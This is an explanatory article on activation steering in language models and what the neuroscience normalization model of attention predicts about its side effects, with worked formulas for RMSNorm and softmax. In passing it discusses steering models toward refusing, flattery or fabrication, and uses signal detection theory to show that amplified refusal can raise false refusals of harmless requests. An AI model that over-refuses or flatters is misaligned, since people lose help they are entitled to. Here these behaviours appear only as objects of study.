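# Amplifying internal features to steer language models, and the side effects that neural gain control predicts

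## What it means to amplify a feature

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the opening words "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With a vector representing the difference between "Love" and "Hate" added partway through the computation, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

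Researchers have since steered models toward or away from refusing requests, flattering users and making up facts. The method needs no retraining, so it takes little compute, and it acts directly on the feature of interest. But that feature shares a vector with everything else the model is computing, so amplifying it may weaken other features. Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem for decades, because attention in the brain also amplifies some signals among many.

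### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, or blocks. The numbers the model computes are its activations, which change with every input, unlike its weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each takes a normalized copy of it, computes an output and adds that output to the original. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write out the steps. Slightly simplified, one layer does this to the vector h at a given position:

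u = h + Attention(N(h))

next h = u + FeedForward(N(u))

Here N is a normalization step. In many recent models it is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its typical size. The running sum h is the residual stream, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer that the blocks read from and write to. In GPT-2-XL it holds 1,600 numbers per token and runs through 48 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which also involves a division, this time by a total.

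The residual stream is a sum, so whatever an experimenter adds at one layer stays available to every later layer unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. A single edit can therefore affect any later computation and change a whole answer.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents. Most steering work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If d is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product d·h measures how strongly the feature is present in h. Some features do not fit this hypothesis. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle.

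A model seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, it could represent them all because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions aren't exactly perpendicular, a push along one slightly changes the reading along many others, even before any later layer processes the change.

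A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions without labels. Its first half computes a long list of feature activations from an activation vector x, and its second half rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

rebuilt x = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes both the error of the rebuilt vector and the total feature activation, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from few active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and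 images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The list of features is incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the listed features, and anyone who looks for side effects only among those features can miss the ones that fall there.

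### A steering vector from two sets of prompts

The commonest recipe for a direction needs no autoencoder. Glass and colleagues wanted one for brevity, so they collected prompts that call for a brief answer and prompts that call for a long one. They ran each prompt through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn, averaged within each set and subtracted:

v = (mean of h over the brief prompts) − (mean of h over the long prompts)

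Dividing v by its length gives a unit direction d for each layer. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, and subtraction removes what the two sets have in common. The vector therefore contains every average difference between the sets, including unwanted ones. If the brief prompts had also been ruder, the vector would contain some rudeness.

Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts and found that adding the positive half alone worked less well than adding the difference. Later versions average the differences over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants, including one that works on individual attention heads instead of the full residual stream, and one that uses the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau,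 2026) distinguishes contrastive negative sets, which express the opposite of the concept, from random ones, which merely lack it.

How well steering works depends on the method used to find the direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two of Google's Gemma models, using lists of 500 concepts. Difference-of-means vectors beat autoencoder features at both steering and detecting concepts, and prompting beat every other method at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the autoencoder features had been poorly labeled. When they used labeled text to match features to concepts, steering came close to a light form of fine-tuning but still fell short of prompting. A weak steering result can therefore reflect a badly chosen direction rather than a problem with amplification itself.

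### Adding, scaling and clamping

Given a unit direction d, there are three ways to amplify the feature. An experimenter can add a fixed amount α:

h′ = h + αd

Or multiply what is already there by a factor g:

h′ = h + (g − 1)(d·h)d

Or clamp, which means setting the feature to a chosen value c whatever it was before:

h′ = h + (c − d·h)d

The first operation changes the feature's strength from d·h to d·h + α, the second changes it to g times d·h, and the third sets it to c. With α = 4, g = 3 and c = 6, all three give the same result only when the original strength is 2.

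| Strength before | After adding 4 | After scaling by 3 | After clamping to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 | 6 |

The most important difference, shown in the top row, is that scaling does nothing to an absent feature, while adding and clamping create it. Glass and colleagues write that amplification by scaling "cannot induce a feature without prior presence". Their brevity test fits this, since every test prompt included an instruction to be brief, and scaling the brevity direction then cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Turner and colleagues instead added a wedding vector while GPT-2-XL continued the words "I went up to my friend and said", which have nothing to do with weddings. The share of continuations containing a wedding-related word rose from about 2% without the vector to over 90% with it added at the best layer.

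The change made by scaling also depends on the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues for scaling because a constant vector ignores how much activations vary between samples and can distort useful directions. The strength along a difference-of-means direction is seldom exactly zero, though, so scaling usually multiplies some background along with the signal. If the background is negative, scaling pushes the feature further down. Autoencoder features are exactly zero on most tokens, so the top row of the table holds literally for them.

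Stoehr and colleagues use scaling more broadly, multiplying whole activation vectors at chosen places in the network so that every feature in a vector grows together. On two simple tasks, this redirected the model's answers about as effectively as adding vectors did, with 912 adjustable parameters compared with about 1.46 million. This is good evidence that the direction needed to steer a model is often already present in its activations, but weaker evidence about amplifying one feature among many.

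Clamping comes from work on autoencoders. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen describe, one computes the feature activations, overwrites one of them, f_i, with c, rebuilds the vector, and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, so the net edit is the third formula with f_i in place of d·h. As the bottom row of the table shows, clamping weakens a feature whose activation was already above c. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids clamping because the same setting may suppress a feature in one context and amplify it in another. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports no essential difference between adding and clamping in its experiments. The two findings are compatible, because clamping to c and adding c are nearly the same edit when the feature starts near zero.

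Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Turner and colleagues typically multiplied their difference vectors by 3 to 15, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to values between 100 and 575. These numbers have different units, and the size of the residual stream varies across layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also expresses each push as a fraction of the stream's usual size at that layer.

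### Gain in a neuron

A neuron responds to a stimulus by firing more often, and its gain is the number that multiplies this response. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second to a faint pattern and 40 times to a clear one. A gain of 1.25 raises these rates to 12.5 and 50 but leaves a silent neuron silent.

Attention changes the gain of visual neurons. In a typical experiment, a monkey keeps its eyes on one point while a cue indicates which place or feature matters, and the experimenter compares a neuron's response to the same image under different cues. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, puts the usual rise in firing at 20 to 30%, with larger changes in later visual areas. Daliri, Kozyrev and Treue (2016), in *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex*, recorded from MT, an area that responds to motion, while monkeys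 watched dots that moved with varying coherence. Attention scaled the response by a similar factor at every coherence level. The effect is less uniform for contrast, where the size of the increase depends on how strong the stimulus is.

Steering resembles experiments on attention in animals. In both, the input stays fixed while one set of signals is amplified, and the experimenter can record how the other signals change. Lindsay reports that when an animal attends to a feature, neurons that represent it fire more and neurons that represent very different features fire less. The leading explanation is divisive normalization, in which each neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of many neurons.

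There are differences to keep in view. Most steering adds a vector, whereas attention mostly multiplies. A feature in a language model is a pattern across many units, and no single neuron need carry it. The brain supplies its own attention signals to circuits that have always received them, while GPT-2 never met a steering vector in training. (The attention inside a transformer layer is a different operation again, in spite of the name.)

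### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Attention research also offers a way to measure improvement, by separating hits from false alarms. For a model that should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. An experimenter who amplifies a refusal feature and counts only hits will nearly always see progress, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

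Signal detection theory separates two things that the hit rate mixes. It supposes that each case produces some amount of evidence, higher on average for harmful requests than for harmless ones but with overlap, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

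d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c indicates a conservative model, which refuses only when the evidence is strong.

Now suppose that steering raises the hit rate from 60% to 80%, and that false alarms rise from 10% to 25%.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
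|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 10% | 0.253 | −1.282 | 1.535 | +0.51 |
| After | 80% | 25% | 0.842 | −0.674 | 1.516 | −0.08 |

Sensitivity has barely changed. The model refuses more readily but is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is not apparent from accuracy alone. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%, because the model was refusing too rarely before. If only one request in ten is harmful, the same change lowers accuracy from 87% to 75.5%, because among 1,000 requests the model refuses 20 more harmful ones and 135 more harmless ones.

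The arithmetic of the three operations suggests that such shifts should be common. Take the simplest case, in which the decision depends on one feature and a fixed threshold. Adding α moves the harmful and the harmless cases up by the same amount, so d′ stays put and only the criterion shifts. Scaling stretches the gap and the spread together, and d′ again stays put. Clamping gives every case the same value and wipes out the information altogether. Sensitivity can rise under scaling if some other noise enters after the amplification and does not grow with it. With a gap Δ between the averages, spread σ in the feature and later noise τ,

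d′ = gΔ / √(g²σ² + τ²)

which climbs with g toward a ceiling of Δ/σ. Adding a constant has no such effect. A real network is not this simple, but the sketch shows what a true improvement requires, namely that the signal gain more than the noise does.

Two recent experiments on steering report both the criterion and d′. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes and marks the unsafe ones red. Before steering, it caught 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms among 28 others. Zhou then added a direction for fear, taken from unrelated photographs, and the hit rate rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. The model now marked 38 buildings red, 10 of them wrongly. The criterion fell from +1.35 to −0.16, and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The drop in d′ is fragile because d′ is undefined when the false-alarm rate is zero. Zhou applied a standard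 correction, but a single false alarm before steering would have put the starting d′ at about 1.03 too. The criterion would still have fallen by a wide margin.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. Two of their models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. The researchers steered five models toward acting. The effect was largest in Mistral-24B, whose rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% while its accuracy fell by about three points. They had chosen steering strengths that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its starting value, so the experiment could not have revealed a large gain in it. Their comparison on benchmarks with a fixed answer word is more informative. Adding a constant to that word's score did as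 well as steering in 19 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, as one would expect if steering had only moved a threshold.

The two quantities can be distinguished in brain activity. According to *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity*, the activity of neurons in the visual area V4 changes with an animal's sensitivity but not with its criterion, while the activity of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex changes with both. So attention can improve perception itself, and the hope is that steering a model by amplifying a feature sometimes does the same.

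Any such amplification raises three questions. The first is when the targeted behavior improves in sensitivity and not only in frequency. The second is what else changes. The third is whether normalization causes any changes in other behaviors, or whether any push of the same size would have caused them.

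## Theory from neuroscience, attention as gain followed by division

By the early 2000s, neuroscientists had recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys in many attention tasks and had reached conflicting conclusions about what attention does to a neuron. *The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) showed that one calculation could produce all of the reported patterns. In the model, attention multiplies the input to some neurons, and the neurons' responses are then divided by pooled activity. This explains why amplifying one signal should weaken others, and the model specifies when this weakening should be large or small.

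### The accounts that needed reconciling

The simplest account held that attention multiplies a neuron's response by a fixed factor. McAdams and Maunsell measured how neurons in area V4 respond to striped patterns, called gratings, at many orientations. Each neuron has a tuning curve that peaks at its preferred orientation, and attention scaled the whole curve upward without changing its width. Attention changes a neuron's response gain when the factor is the same for weak and strong stimuli, so that even the neuron's maximum response grows.

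In Treue and Martinez-Trujillo's feature-similarity gain model, the gain factor varies from neuron to neuron. It is above 1 when the attended feature matches the feature a neuron prefers well, and below 1 when the match is poor. *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* describes their experiment, in which they recorded from the motion area MT while two patterns of moving dots lay in a neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual scene that can drive it. One pattern moved opposite to the neuron's preferred direction, and the other moved in one of 12 directions. Attending to the variable pattern raised the neuron's gain, and attending to the opposite pattern lowered it.

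In Desimone and Duncan's biased competition model, neurons that represent different stimuli compete, and attention biases the competition toward the attended stimulus. This differs only subtly from feature-similarity gain when two stimuli drive the same neuron. As *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex* points out, biased competition must then act on the separate representations of the two stimuli, while feature-similarity gain need only turn the neuron's overall response up or down.

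The fourth account was contrast gain. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone varied the contrast of a grating, meaning the difference between its light and dark stripes. Attention had a large effect on V4 neurons at intermediate contrasts and a modest one at high contrasts, as if it had made the grating clearer. But Williford and Maunsell ran a similar experiment in V4 and found that attention raised responses by about 80% at low contrasts and still by about 20% at the highest. Neither a fixed factor nor a pure change in contrast gain fits that result.

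### Dividing by a pool

The retina divides the light at each point by the average light around it. The quotient measures how a point differs from its surroundings, and it changes little as the day darkens. *Normalization models of attention* (Denison, 2024) explains the purpose of this division with the example of a boat in a harbor, which people recognize both in the bright morning and in the dark evening.

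The visual cortex performs a similar division on contrast. A neuron that prefers vertical stripes responds less when horizontal stripes overlie the vertical ones, even if horizontal stripes alone have no effect on it. In the early 1990s, Heeger and others explained such findings by divisive normalization:

response of neuron j = E_j / (σ + pooled E)

E_j is the stimulus drive, the response the neuron would give without suppression. The pool includes many neurons with different preferences, and σ is a constant. Horizontal stripes add to the pool but not to E_j, so the response falls. Denison stresses that division can only scale a response that something else has driven, whereas subtraction would lower activity in every case. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* notes that the same calculation describes neurons at several stages of sensory processing and in different phyla.

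For a single grating, the drive and the pool both grow in proportion to its contrast c (here c is contrast, not the criterion of signal detection theory). The response becomes

r = a·c / (c + σ)

where a is the maximum response and σ is the contrast that produces half of it. Take a = 100 and σ = 0.2. The response is 20 at a contrast of 0.05, 50 at 0.2 and 80 at 0.8. The first fourfold increase in contrast multiplies the response by 2.5, and the next by only 1.6, because the divisor has become large.

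### The model step by step

Reynolds and Heeger apply this to a whole population of neurons, each labeled by the place x and the orientation θ that it prefers.

1. The stimulus gives every neuron a drive E(x, θ), which is large when the neuron's preferences match the stimulus.
2. Attention multiplies each drive by the corresponding value of an attention field, A(x, θ). The field is 1 for most neurons and greater than 1 for those that represent the attended place or feature.
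3. A weighted average of the products A·E, taken over a wide range of places and orientations, gives the suppressive drive S.
4. The response is R = A·E / (S + σ), with a firing threshold that silences very small values.

The pool is much broader than the region that drives a neuron. In the simulations it was four times as wide in space and, for V4 neurons, six times as wide in orientation. Stimuli that would never make a neuron fire can therefore suppress it.

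The order of steps 2 and 3 matters most. Because the gain comes before the division, it enters both the numerator and the divisor. An earlier model by Boynton multiplied the responses after the division, which would scale a neuron's response by the same factor at every contrast and leave its neighbors' responses unchanged. Such a model can explain why some neurons respond less under attention only if their gain is below 1. The Reynolds and Heeger model never requires a gain below 1, because a larger divisor also lowers responses.

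### Contrast gain and response gain as two limits

Suppose first that the stimulus is small and the attention field is broad. Everything active in the pool then lies inside the attention field, so the same gain g multiplies the numerator and the whole suppressive drive:

r = a·g·c / (g·c + σ) = a·c / (c + σ/g)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by g gives the second form. Attention lowers the half-maximum contrast from σ to σ/g and leaves the maximum response, a, unchanged. This is a pure change in contrast gain, so a neuron with g = 2 responds exactly as if the contrast had doubled.

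Now make the stimulus large and the attention field narrow. The parts of the stimulus that surround the attended region still feed the pool, with a weight b, but attention does not amplify them:

r = a·g·c / (g·c + b·c + σ)

At high contrast σ hardly matters, and the response levels off at a·g/(g + b) instead of the a/(1 + b) it reaches without attention. Attention raises the maximum response, so its effect approaches a change in response gain. With a = 100, σ = 0.2, g = 2 and b = 0.8, the two cases compare as follows.

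| Contrast | Broad field, small stimulus | Change | Narrow field, large stimulus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0 → 33.3 | +67% | 17.2 → 29.4 | +71% |
| 0.2 | 50.0 → 66.7 | +33% | 35.7 → 52.6 | +47% |
| 0.8 | 80.0 → 88.9 | +11% | 48.8 → 65.6 | +34% |

How widely attention spreads makes almost no difference for weak stimuli, because σ dominates the divisor in both cases. For strong stimuli, the narrow field gives three times the benefit. Even so, the narrow case in the table falls short of pure response gain, which would be +100% in every row. Reynolds and Heeger keep b between 0 and 1 in this equation, which limits the increase at very high contrast to a third when g = 2. If the unamplified part of the pool had 20 times the weight of the amplified part, the increase would be 91%. Nearly pure response gain therefore requires the amplified signal to be only a small part of a large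 pool.

The model reconciles the two V4 experiments in this way. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone used small gratings, while Williford and Maunsell used gratings that filled the receptive field. Their monkeys also had to plan an accurate eye movement to the target, which may have narrowed the focus of attention. This narrowing is a guess, as Reynolds and Heeger acknowledge, because neither experiment measured the attention field.

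The measured effect of attention also depends on the baseline. Suppose two features always have the same strength c and share one pool, and an experimenter compares attention to the first with attention to the second. The divisor is g·c + c + σ in both conditions. The first feature's response is proportional to g·c when it is attended and to c when the second is attended, so the two responses differ by a factor of exactly g at every strength, which is pure response gain. If either condition were instead compared with no attention, the attended feature would show a benefit that shrinks as c grows.

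### What happens to the competitors

Two features, each with a drive of 10, share a summed pool with σ = 1. Both outputs are 10/21, or 0.48. Doubling the first feature's drive changes the divisor to 31:

- first feature: 20/31 = 0.65
- second feature: 10/31 = 0.32

The second feature's drive has not changed, but its output has fallen by about a third. If the doubling came after the division, as in Boynton's model, the outputs would be 0.95 and 0.48.

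A little algebra gives the general rule. Let f be the share of the divisor that comes from the amplified drive before amplification, here 10/21. Multiplying that drive by g multiplies the whole divisor by 1 + (g − 1)f. So

target's output changes by the factor g / (1 + (g − 1)f)

each competitor's output changes by the factor 1 / (1 + (g − 1)f)

When f is close to 0, the target receives nearly the full gain and the competitors lose almost nothing. When f is close to 1, the target gains almost nothing and the competitors shrink by a factor of nearly g. The ratio of target to competitor grows by a factor of exactly g whatever f is, because both have the same divisor. The percentages in the table above come from the same rule, with f as the share of the divisor that lies inside the attention field.

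A competing neuron loses a smaller share of its response when its own input is strong. Suppose a neuron's preferred stimulus has contrast c, and a second stimulus with a fixed contrast of 0.3 adds only to the normalization pool. If attention doubles the second stimulus's contribution, the neuron's response falls from 100c/(c + 0.5) to 100c/(c + 0.8). This is a drop of 35% at c = 0.05 and 19% at c = 0.8. Reynolds and Heeger use this case to explain recordings from MT in which attention to a non-preferred direction mostly changed the contrast gain for the preferred one.

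The rule also accounts for the findings behind feature-similarity gain. If attention is directed to a place regardless of orientation, A is the same at every orientation, so the whole tuning curve scales up. If attention is directed to one direction of motion, neurons tuned near it receive extra drive, while the responses of neurons tuned elsewhere are only divided by a larger number. Activity across the population becomes more sharply peaked, with lower flanks, even though no neuron's gain (A) drops below 1.

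### Pools that treat features unequally

In the original model, all features contribute almost equally to the pool. Later work dropped this assumption because neurons differ greatly in how much attention changes their responses. Ni, Ray and Maunsell (2012), in *Tuned Normalization Explains the Size of Attention Modulations*, found that much of this variation among MT neurons follows from tuned normalization, in which some stimuli contribute more than others to a neuron's divisor. The strength of normalization also varies. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, used an index that is 0 when the response to two overlaid gratings equals the sum of the separate responses, and 0.33 when it equals their average. The median was 0.13 to 0.15 in mice, with a wide spread, and about 0.2 in macaque MT. Normalization is thus often weaker than the full averaging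 that simple versions of the theory suggest.

Verhoef and Maunsell, in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, wrote a tuned model for two stimuli with drives L₁ and L₂. When attention is on the first,

R = (β·L₁ + L₂) / (β·α₁ + α₂ + σ)

where β is the attentional gain and the α terms set how much suppression each location contributes. Fitted to each of 728 V4 neurons, the model explained a median of 87% of the variance in responses. With a single β for every neuron it still explained 86%. When the researchers instead fixed the suppression weights and let β vary, the figure fell to 77%. So a roughly uniform attention signal can have very different effects on different neurons, depending on what their divisors contain. They also found that shifting attention between two stimuli changed a neuron's response strongly only if the neuron responded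 differently to the two and if one of them suppressed it.

The pool may also give extra weight to a neuron's own input. Schwedhelm, Krishna and Treue (2016), in *An Extended Normalization Model of Attention Accounts for Feature-Based Attentional Enhancement*, include a parameter N for this:

R = A·E / (N·A·E + (1 − N)·S + σ)

With N = 0 this is the original model. With N = 1 each neuron divides only by itself, which produces pure contrast gain and removes competitor suppression. In the two-feature example above, N = 0.5 would cut the competitor's loss from 32% to 24%.

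The tuning of the normalization pool affects which competing features lose the most. An untuned pool lowers them all by the same percentage. But similar visual features tend to normalize each other more than dissimilar ones do, according to work summarized in *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*. In that case, the features most similar to the amplified one should lose the most. Feature-similarity gain implies that opposite features lose the most. *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity* reports that when monkeys attended to a neuron's preferred direction, its tuning curve was lowest at intermediate directions, 60 to 90 degrees away. The model that fitted this pattern combined narrow excitation with broad inhibition, and attention mainly strengthened the inhibition.

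### Where the gain acts

Attention may change the weights on a neuron's inputs instead of the inputs themselves. In *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, Lee and Maunsell (2009) model a neuron's response to several stimuli as a weighted average of its responses to each one alone. Attention raises the weight of the attended stimulus. Suppose a neuron fires at 60 to one stimulus and at 10 to another. With equal weights, it fires at 35 to the pair. Doubling the first weight gives about 43, and doubling the second gives about 27. With only the first stimulus present, changing its weight barely affects the response, which stays near 60. This explains why attention has a much larger effect when two stimuli share a receptive field, about six times larger in Lee and Maunsell's simulation.

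*A normalization model suggests that attention changes the weighting of inputs* (2017) extends the idea to connections between brain areas. It starts from the finding that attention makes similarly tuned neurons within an area fluctuate less in step with one another, but makes neurons in the primary visual cortex fluctuate more in step with those in MT. If attention also gives more weight to the attended inputs that one area sends to the next, that would help explain the stronger coupling between areas.

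Miconi and VanRullen object that attention seems to act mainly on higher areas such as V4 and MT, not on the areas that supply their input. They built a model in which attention modulates a higher area and feedback connections carry the modulation down. With short-range inhibition, the model reproduces many of the same effects. A good fit to the normalization equation is therefore weak evidence about the circuit. Reynolds and Heeger make no claim about the circuit, and they list several mechanisms that could carry out the division, including inhibition by neighboring neurons and the temporary weakening of synapses.

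Their model also covers only average responses. It doesn't explain why attention makes neurons' responses less variable from trial to trial. Because d′ depends on that variability, normalization alone is not enough to determine whether amplification improves sensitivity or only moves the criterion.

### Can a flexible attention field fit anything?

Reynolds and Heeger write that the attention field can have "any possible distribution over space and feature dimensions", with each distribution representing a different strategy. If attention raises the maximum response in one experiment and not in another, a modeler can therefore always suppose that the animals spread their attention differently. Reynolds and Heeger chose parameters, and in places added baseline activity, to make their simulations resemble the data. The resemblance shows that one equation can produce all the patterns, but it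 does not test the equation.

Current models still have this freedom, and each addition to it makes a good fit less informative. In *Dynamic representation of sound locations during task engagement in marmoset auditory cortex*, the attention and suppression fields may drift away from the stimulus, and the suppression field may broaden. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* also lets both fields drift.

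However, experimenters can control both the size of the stimulus and, with suitable cues, the spread of attention. The model's main prediction is that changing both should turn contrast gain into response gain within a single experiment, and behavioral studies have since tested this. Schwedhelm and colleagues add that the model rules out some results, such as a loss of contrast gain without a loss of response gain when the only change is a wider focus of attention.

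They then found roughly that pattern. Six people judged directions of motion after cues that indicated either a narrow or a wide range of directions. The narrow cue produced both kinds of gain, while only response gain was clear with the wide cue. The original model came close to the data only with an implausibly narrow pool, about 12 degrees wide, and even then it missed part of the pattern. Adding tuned normalization raised the adjusted share of variance explained from 86% to about 90%. The model can therefore fail, though here its failure led to an extension with more parameters. Schwedhelm and colleagues also note that attention might have changed how people weighed the evidence when deciding, in which case the mismatch would be weak evidence about normalization in sensory neurons.

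The objection is weaker for steering. An experimenter who amplifies a feature in a language model chooses the gain and knows which direction it was applied to, so there is no hidden attention field to adjust afterward.

### Four predictions

Increasing the gain should bring diminishing returns for the target. The two-feature example gives the whole dose-response curve:

| Gain on first feature | First feature | Second feature |
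|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

As the gain rises from 8 to 16, the target's output rises by only 6%, while the competitor's falls by nearly half. Saturation alone is not strong evidence for normalization, because any system with a maximum output levels off.

Competitor suppression is a more distinctive prediction. Amplifying a feature should weaken only the other features that share its pool, even when the amplification leaves their own drive unchanged. If the pool is untuned, all the competitors should fall by the same percentage and keep their order. If the losses depend on similarity to the target, the pool must be tuned or some other process must be involved.

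The relative benefit should be largest when evidence for the target is weak but present, because a weak signal adds little to its own divisor. Competitors should also lose the least in that case.

Finally, both the benefit and the side effects should depend on how narrowly the gain applies. Doubling both features in the example raises each output only from 0.476 to 0.488, because the divisor almost doubles too. Doubling only one raises its output by 35% and lowers the other's.

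## Theory for transformers, what the same arithmetic predicts

A transformer divides by a pooled quantity in three places. Each half of a layer begins by dividing the residual stream by its overall size, attention divides by a total over tokens, and the final step divides by a total over the vocabulary. In the visual cortex, amplifying one input to a shared pool lowers the other outputs. The same should happen in a transformer, but its pools and the size of the effect differ from the brain's and from one pool to another.

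### The three divisions

Most current models normalize with RMSNorm. For a residual vector h, it computes

N(h)_i = γ_i · h_i / √(ε + mean of h_j² over all entries)

where training sets the weight γ_i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed this as a simpler form of LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, μ, before dividing:

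LN(h)_i = β_i + γ_i · (h_i − μ) / √(ε + mean of (h_j − μ)² over all entries)

If μ is zero, the division is the same in both. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, compare such steps with divisive normalization in the brain. Both keep activity in a useful range by pooling over many units, but the brain's version has no subtraction, and neurons may be unable to compute a standard deviation. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the original transformer normalized after each block, while most newer ones normalize before it. Attention receives a normalized input either way.

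The second division is inside attention. The current token supplies a query vector q, and each token it can see supplies a key vector k_i with d_k entries. The weight on token i is

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d_k) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d_k)

and the output is an average of the tokens' value vectors under these weights. The third division turns the score y_z of each possible next token, its logit, into a probability:

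p_z = exp(y_z) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

Both of these are softmaxes. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) treats softmax attention as a special case of Heeger's equation, with an exponential applied to each drive before the division. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) points out that the brain's version raises each drive to a power instead. This matters for steering because an exponential turns addition into multiplication. Adding 1.1 to a score triples its numerator, so an additive edit upstream can act as a gain in the softmax.

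A softmax also has no constant σ in its divisor, so its outputs always sum to one, and a model cannot lower all its attention weights at once, even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows one consequence in single-layer models trained to respond to a trigger token. At every position without the trigger, the models put nearly all their attention on the first token. Models with an unnormalized form of attention did the task about as well and put almost no weight on that token, so the division also affects what a network learns.

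### Amplifying one feature before RMSNorm

Suppose a residual vector contains a target feature of size 3 and other content with a combined size of 10 at right angles to it. The vector's length is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by this length, apart from the learned weights and a constant factor. The numbers below are derived from the formula and are not published findings.

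| Gain on target | Length | Target after division | Other content after division | Loss to other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.29 | 0.96 | none |
| 2 | 11.7 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 18.0 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 42% |
| 10 | 31.6 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 67% |

Doubling the target therefore costs everything else about a tenth of its normalized size, and multiplying it by five costs 42%. The general rule resembles the one for the visual cortex, except that RMSNorm pools squares. If f is the target's share of the squared length before amplification, here 9/109 or about 8%, then

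target changes by the factor g / √(1 + (g² − 1)f)

everything else changes by the factor 1 / √(1 + (g² − 1)f)

Many features have a much smaller share than 8%. If f is 1%, doubling the feature shrinks the rest by only 1.5%, while a tenfold gain shrinks it by 29%. Division should therefore be a minor cause of side effects when steering is gentle and a major one when it is strong.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same factor for transformers that generate video. In these models, one entry of the vector can peak at 58 to 110 times the average entry. If that entry has size A and the squares of all the others sum to E, RMSNorm multiplies the others by 1/√(1 + A²/E), and LayerNorm does nearly the same. In one model, enlarging this entry at chosen tokens made the next block's attention and feed-forward outputs smaller at those tokens, and erasing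 it made them larger. The feed-forward outputs at other tokens hardly changed, as expected if each token has its own divisor. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the entry is far larger than an ordinary feature.

The formula also shows what kind of gain to expect. A feature of size s among other content of size R has the normalized strength

g·s / √(g²s² + R²) = s / √(s² + (R/g)²)

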